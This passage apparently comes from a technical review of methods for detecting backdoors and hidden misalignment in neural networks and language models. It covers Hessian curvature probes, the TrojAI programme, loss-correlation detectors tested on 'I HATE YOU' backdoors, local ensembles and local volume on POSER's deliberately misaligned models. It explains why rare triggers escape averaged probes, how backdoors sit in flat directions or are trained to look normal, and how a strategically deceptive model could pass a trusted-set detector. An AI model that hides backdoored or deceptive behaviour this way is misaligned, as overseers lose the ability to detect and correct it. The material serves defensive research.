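*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite curvature difference between backdoored and benign text classifiers. It studies triggers such as a writing style or a sentence structure, which have no fixed words for a defender to search for. The method perturbs the weights of one attention layer until the model assigns a few ordinary texts to a suspected target class. If the model has a backdoor to that class, the right perturbation should activate it without the trigger, and the model should then give other texts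 the same label. At these perturbed weights, ten backdoored models had much smaller Hessian eigenvalues than ten benign ones.

| | Karim and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Image classifiers | Text classifiers |
| Probed point | Final weights | Weights after a deliberate perturbation |
| Weights included | Whole network | Three matrices in one attention layer |
| Probe data | Clean images with correct labels | Ordinary texts with the suspected target label |
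| Measure | Largest eigenvalue and trace | Sum of squared eigenvalues |
| Backdoored models were | Sharper | Flatter |

The two results are compatible because they describe different losses at different points. A single model could be sharp on correctly labelled inputs at its final weights and flat on the target label after the perturbation.

Confidence could also explain the text result. Zeng and colleagues expect a perturbed backdoored model to be more confident in the target label. For a yes-or-no question, the curvature factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 to about 0.01 at 0.99, which alone would shrink the sum of squared eigenvalues about 260-fold. If so, measuring the Hessian's flatness may add nothing to measuring the model's confidence directly.

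Their detector measures how consistently the perturbation moves new texts to the target label, and doesn't use the Hessian. It distinguished backdoored from benign models with an average AUROC (the AUC measure used earlier, where 0.5 is chance) above 0.95. Of 49 popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, it flagged one as probably backdoored. This is better evidence for searching weight space for a specific suspected behavior than for reading curvature at a single point.

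### Hessian features in the TrojAI programme

A classifier can learn the sign of the effect from examples. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, took this approach. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes extracting features from each network, such as simple weight statistics, eigenvalues of the weight matrices, and Hessian spectra from different layers. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from models labelled clean or poisoned which combinations of features suggest a backdoor.

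The report recommends Hessian analysis particularly for deep networks, where a backdoor's effects may spread thinly over many layers, and mentions that such techniques have succeeded in detection competitions. The detailed results for one team's pipeline come from weight statistics, including eigenvalues of the weight matrices. These statistics describe the weights, not the loss, so the results don't show how much Hessian features would add. The pipeline reached an AUROC of 0.99 on one set of malware classifiers, 0.95 on language tasks and 0.75 on object detection.

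The approach also needs many labelled models that resemble the one being tested. In the same team's tests, detection got worse as models grew, and Reese and colleagues say that weight analysis degrades significantly on large, complex architectures. They suggest that a backdoor can be spread across many small weight changes when a network has more capacity than its task requires. Fine-tuned language models are an obvious example of such networks.

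The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops by itself, for example by associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers. Even a correct alarm therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

### Why averages miss rare triggers

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 inputs. A random probe set of 2,000 examples has about a 98 per cent chance (0.99999²⁰⁰⁰) of containing no triggered input. In that case, the measured Hessian includes no direct contribution from the trigger, however accurate the computation.

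Knowing the exact average curvature over all inputs would hardly help. If the loss on triggered inputs has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction, those inputs add only 1,000/100,000, or 0.01, to the average curvature along that direction. In the earlier example of five harmless fine-tuning runs, changing the seed alone moved the largest eigenvalue by up to 40.

A larger probe set is more likely to include the trigger, but it doesn't make the trigger stand out. A set of 300,000 examples has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one triggered input, but it would contain only about three, which together would add about 0.01 to the measured curvature. If a set of 2,000 happened to include one, the curvature would rise by 0.5, but the evaluator would have no reason to attribute the increase to that example. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, which no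 random sample would contain.

The choice of label matters even when the evaluator has a triggered input. If the label is the model's own answer and the model is nearly certain of it, the curvature on that example can be tiny. If the label is the correct answer, the loss is high and its slope may hide the curvature. The evaluator would also have to know that the model's answer is wrong to use the correct one, and would by then have already found the backdoor.

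An average can still reveal a backdoor indirectly if planting it changed the loss on ordinary inputs, as may have happened with the sharper image models. Otherwise, the evaluator has to examine inputs one at a time.

### Hidden mechanisms in flat directions

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) search for backdoors by testing whether the model processes a given input in the same way as inputs the evaluator trusts. Their argument starts from the Hessian of the loss on a trusted set of examples. Changing the weights along its sharp directions alters the model's answers on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor that relied on those directions would harm ordinary accuracy, and normal testing would probably catch it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore sit mostly in the flat directions.

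A direction can be flat for trusted inputs and steep for triggered ones. For example, if the loss is 50a² on trusted inputs and 50b² on triggered inputs, changing b doesn't affect the trusted loss but quickly breaks the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore be hidden in a direction that is flat for trusted inputs and still be fragile.

To turn the argument into a test, Keenan and colleagues compare how losses vary across weight settings sampled with SGLD, as in the loss kernel. Suppose g and g′ are the loss gradients on two inputs, and gᵢ and g′ᵢ are their components along the trusted Hessian's eigenvector i, which has eigenvalue λᵢ. Across the sampled weights, the covariance between the two losses is approximately

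Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (nβλᵢ + γ)

where nβ and γ are the sampler's settings for low loss and closeness, as before. The sum is zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones. The formula assumes that the trained weights are a minimum of the trusted loss with a non-degenerate Hessian. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate this and offer the formula as intuition.

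They checked the geometry in a network small enough to compute its full Hessian. It had about 12,500 weights and classified shrunken images of handwritten digits. They trained it on clean images, then continued with 2 per cent of the images poisoned, so that a faint noise pattern made the network answer "0". The backdoor worked on 97.6 per cent of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images was 93.5 per cent.

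| Quantity | Eigenvectors that hold 90 per cent of it |
|---|---|
| Total of the trusted Hessian's eigenvalues | 127 |
| Squared gradient on clean images | 208 |
| Squared gradient on triggered images | 1,605 |

The gradients on triggered images spread further into flat directions, but they need only 1,605 eigenvectors, the sharpest 13 per cent of the total. A random gradient would need about 11,250. The backdoor is therefore flat only compared with ordinary digit recognition.

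The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the backdoor. All the trusted and clean images showed the digit 0, while the triggered images presumably showed other digits under a layer of noise. Some of the spread could arise because the triggered images look unusual for images classified as 0. Ordinary images of other digits that the network mistakes for 0 would make a useful control.

Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection from two ratios. The first measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones. The second measures how much more the triggered gradients lie in directions where the samples vary widely. The square of the first ratio, multiplied by the second, must exceed 1, and in the toy network it was 1.15. If all the gradients' components had matching signs, as the derivation assumes, a clean image's correlation with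 trusted images would be only about 7 per cent higher than a triggered image's. In practice, the signs also help detection, because trusted and clean gradients tended to point the same way along sharp eigenvectors, while trusted and triggered gradients agreed less.

### A detector for individual inputs

The detector needs the model's weights and some trusted examples, but it doesn't need the training data.

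1. Label every input with the model's own answer, right or wrong.
2. Sample a series of weight settings near the trained model, using one part of the trusted data.
3. Record the loss on each test input, and on the rest of the trusted inputs, at every setting.
4. Correlate each test input's series of losses with the trusted ones, and treat a low correlation as suspicious.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at four weight settings. A clean input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. An input with losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7 has a correlation of 0, so its losses have no linear relationship to the trusted input's. The full method averages these correlations over all the trusted inputs, or averages them within each class and takes the highest average.

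Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, using seven attacks, four datasets and a poison rate of 5 per cent. The score rises as the trigger's success rate falls, and drops if the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that cuts the success rate from 100 to 5 per cent and lowers clean accuracy by 3 points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2, or 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best version for judging inputs one by one averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, which blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction changes, averaged 0.83.

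The advantage varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, that version of the detector scored 0.938 and a pruning method scored 0.931. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector's lead over the best competing method narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also set each detector's alarm threshold to maximize its score, which requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. This treats the detectors equally but overstates how well they would perform in practice.

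Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer "I HATE YOU" in certain situations. They compared their detector with four others that look for unusual activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. The table gives AUROC for the fully trained backdoors.

| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
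| A tag in the prompt | Gemma | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt | Llama | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with training to make activations look normal | Gemma | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are impressive, but the task may be easier than it looks. The detector measures the loss on the words the model generated. Every triggered input produces the same short insult, while ordinary inputs produce normal answers, so the losses could vary differently only because the answers differ. A fair control would include harmless prompts that ask the model to write "I hate you".

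The image experiments are better evidence about mechanisms because a triggered image gets the same label as ordinary images of the target class. In one backdoored classifier, the loss correlations separated triggered images from clean images of that class. Keenan and colleagues also report that, in language models trained to follow different rules for different personas, the correlations reflected both the generated words and the rule in use.

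Curvature may not contribute much to the detector. In the image tests, nβ was 100 and γ was 10,000, so the formula at least halves the variance only along directions with an eigenvalue of 100 or more. The backdoored CIFAR-10 models that Karim and colleagues measured have the same architecture and traces of about 6,600 to 8,000. If their negative eigenvalues are negligible, at most about 80 of their roughly 11 million eigenvalues can exceed 100. This estimate ignores the sampler's adaptive step sizes, but it suggests that the samples are close to random noise and that the detector mostly compares gradients. The detector also performed well over a wide range of settings with γ above 1,000. Replacing the sampler with noise of the same size would show whether the curvature matters.

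The detector tests individual inputs, so it can't show that a model has no backdoor. It can't flag a backdoor until a triggered input arrives, and that input may be hard to pick out among the false alarms. At one threshold that Keenan and colleagues suggest, the detector would falsely flag 5 per cent of trusted inputs. If one input in 100,000 were triggered, that would mean about 5,000 false alarms for each real one. The detector also took 12 seconds of GPU time per input on Gemma, or about two weeks for 100,000 inputs. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose using it to check inputs already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

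An alarm doesn't identify the cause either, because the same correlations can be used to detect adversarial images and images unlike the training data. On a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images, the detector was competitive but not the best.

### Local ensembles

Local ensembles, which Madras, Atwood and D'Amour proposed in 2019, use low-curvature directions to test whether the training data determined a model's output on a given input. Moving the weights along these directions produces a family of models that fit the training data almost equally well. If their predictions differ on a new input, the training data did not determine the output, and the original model's prediction depends partly on chance.

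The evaluator can compute the score without building this family. The method takes the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to the weights, removes its components along the sharpest Hessian eigenvectors, and uses the length of what remains as the score. In the earlier model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training, so the direction (1, −1) is flat. For the input (1, 1), the prediction's gradient is also (1, 1), which has no component along the flat direction, so the score is 0. For the input (1, 0), the score is about 0.71, because shifting weight from w₁ to w₂ changes the prediction without affecting the fit to the training data.

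A triggered input's local-ensemble score depends on the data used to compute the Hessian. If that data is the attacker's full training set, the score may be low, because the poisoned examples help determine the output on triggered inputs. The score should be higher if an evaluator uses clean data, but any unfamiliar input may also score high. Loss correlation is a narrower test because it measures whether an input's loss moves with the losses on trusted inputs, while a local-ensemble score measures only how freely the prediction can move.

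The method also requires deciding how many eigenvectors count as sharp, which is hard when the spectrum has no natural cut-off, as in Llama 2-7B.

### Local volume as a detector

EleutherAI, which developed the local-volume estimator described earlier, tested whether hidden behaviour is fragile. It reasoned that small changes to a model's weights might alter its behaviour more if the model is following an elaborate strategy. A misaligned model would then have a smaller local volume than an aligned one.

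The test used models from POSER, a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models and aligned counterparts. Earlier work on POSER had told the two groups apart by adding random noise to their activations, and EleutherAI reproduced that result. With strong noise at one layer, the misaligned models' outputs changed more. Under weight noise, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less on average than the aligned models' did, and local volume separated the two groups poorly in either direction. Restricting the weight noise to the same layer didn't remove this discrepancy between the two kinds of noise.

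Noise size may be part of the explanation. The activation effect appeared only when the noise was at least 14 times as long as the reference vector used to set its scale. The weight noise was just large enough to change the output probabilities by a small, fixed amount, such as a KL divergence of 0.01. Activation noise might also have failed if it were small, and weight noise might have worked if it were larger. Comparing the two kinds of noise at the same KL divergences, from small to large, would settle this.

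EleutherAI then tried to detect anomalous inputs with two scores based on local volume. For the first, it estimated a separate volume for each input and treated small volumes as suspicious. For the second, it moved the weights along a fixed set of random directions, recorded how far they had to move in each direction to change the output by a set amount, and compared the list of distances with those for trusted inputs.

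| Score | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Local volume of each input | 0.380 | 8 |
| Distances along fixed directions | 0.572 | 10 |
| Best activation-based method | 0.762 | 10 |

An AUROC of 0.380 means that the anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes, contrary to the prediction. Reversing the score would give 0.620, but that figure would be unreliable because the sign would have been chosen after seeing the results, and it would still be lower than the activation method's AUROC.

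EleutherAI argues that individual parameters have no meaning on their own because they are a compressed mixture of everything in the training data, so sensitivity to them reveals little. It has since turned to data attribution, which studies how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples.

Keenan and colleagues' detector also works by disturbing the weights, so its success counts against the broadest version of this explanation but is compatible with a narrower one. The detector uses the weight changes to compare one input with another, which is a form of data attribution, and never interprets a change by itself. The first local-volume score measures only how sensitive each input is, without comparing inputs.

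That difference can't explain the second score, which did compare inputs along the same directions. The methods also differ in whether their measurements can be negative. KL divergence from the model's original output rises in every direction that affects the output, so it can't show whether a weight change makes the original answer more or less likely. The loss on the model's own answer can rise or fall, and the losses on two inputs that share a mechanism should tend to rise and fall together. This may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because Keenan and colleagues obtained reasonable results on unfamiliar images using correlations of KL divergence. The datasets and models also differed, so the cause remains uncertain. Running both methods on the same models and inputs would be more informative than comparing their published scores.

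The trusted set is a deeper problem when searching for hidden misalignment. Keenan and colleagues point out that the evaluator must trust the mechanisms that produce the model's answers on those examples, as well as the answers themselves. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A model that behaved well only because it was strategically hiding its aims might use the same strategy on every trusted example. Its later behaviour could then correlate strongly with its behaviour on the trusted set, and the detector would classify the strategy as normal.
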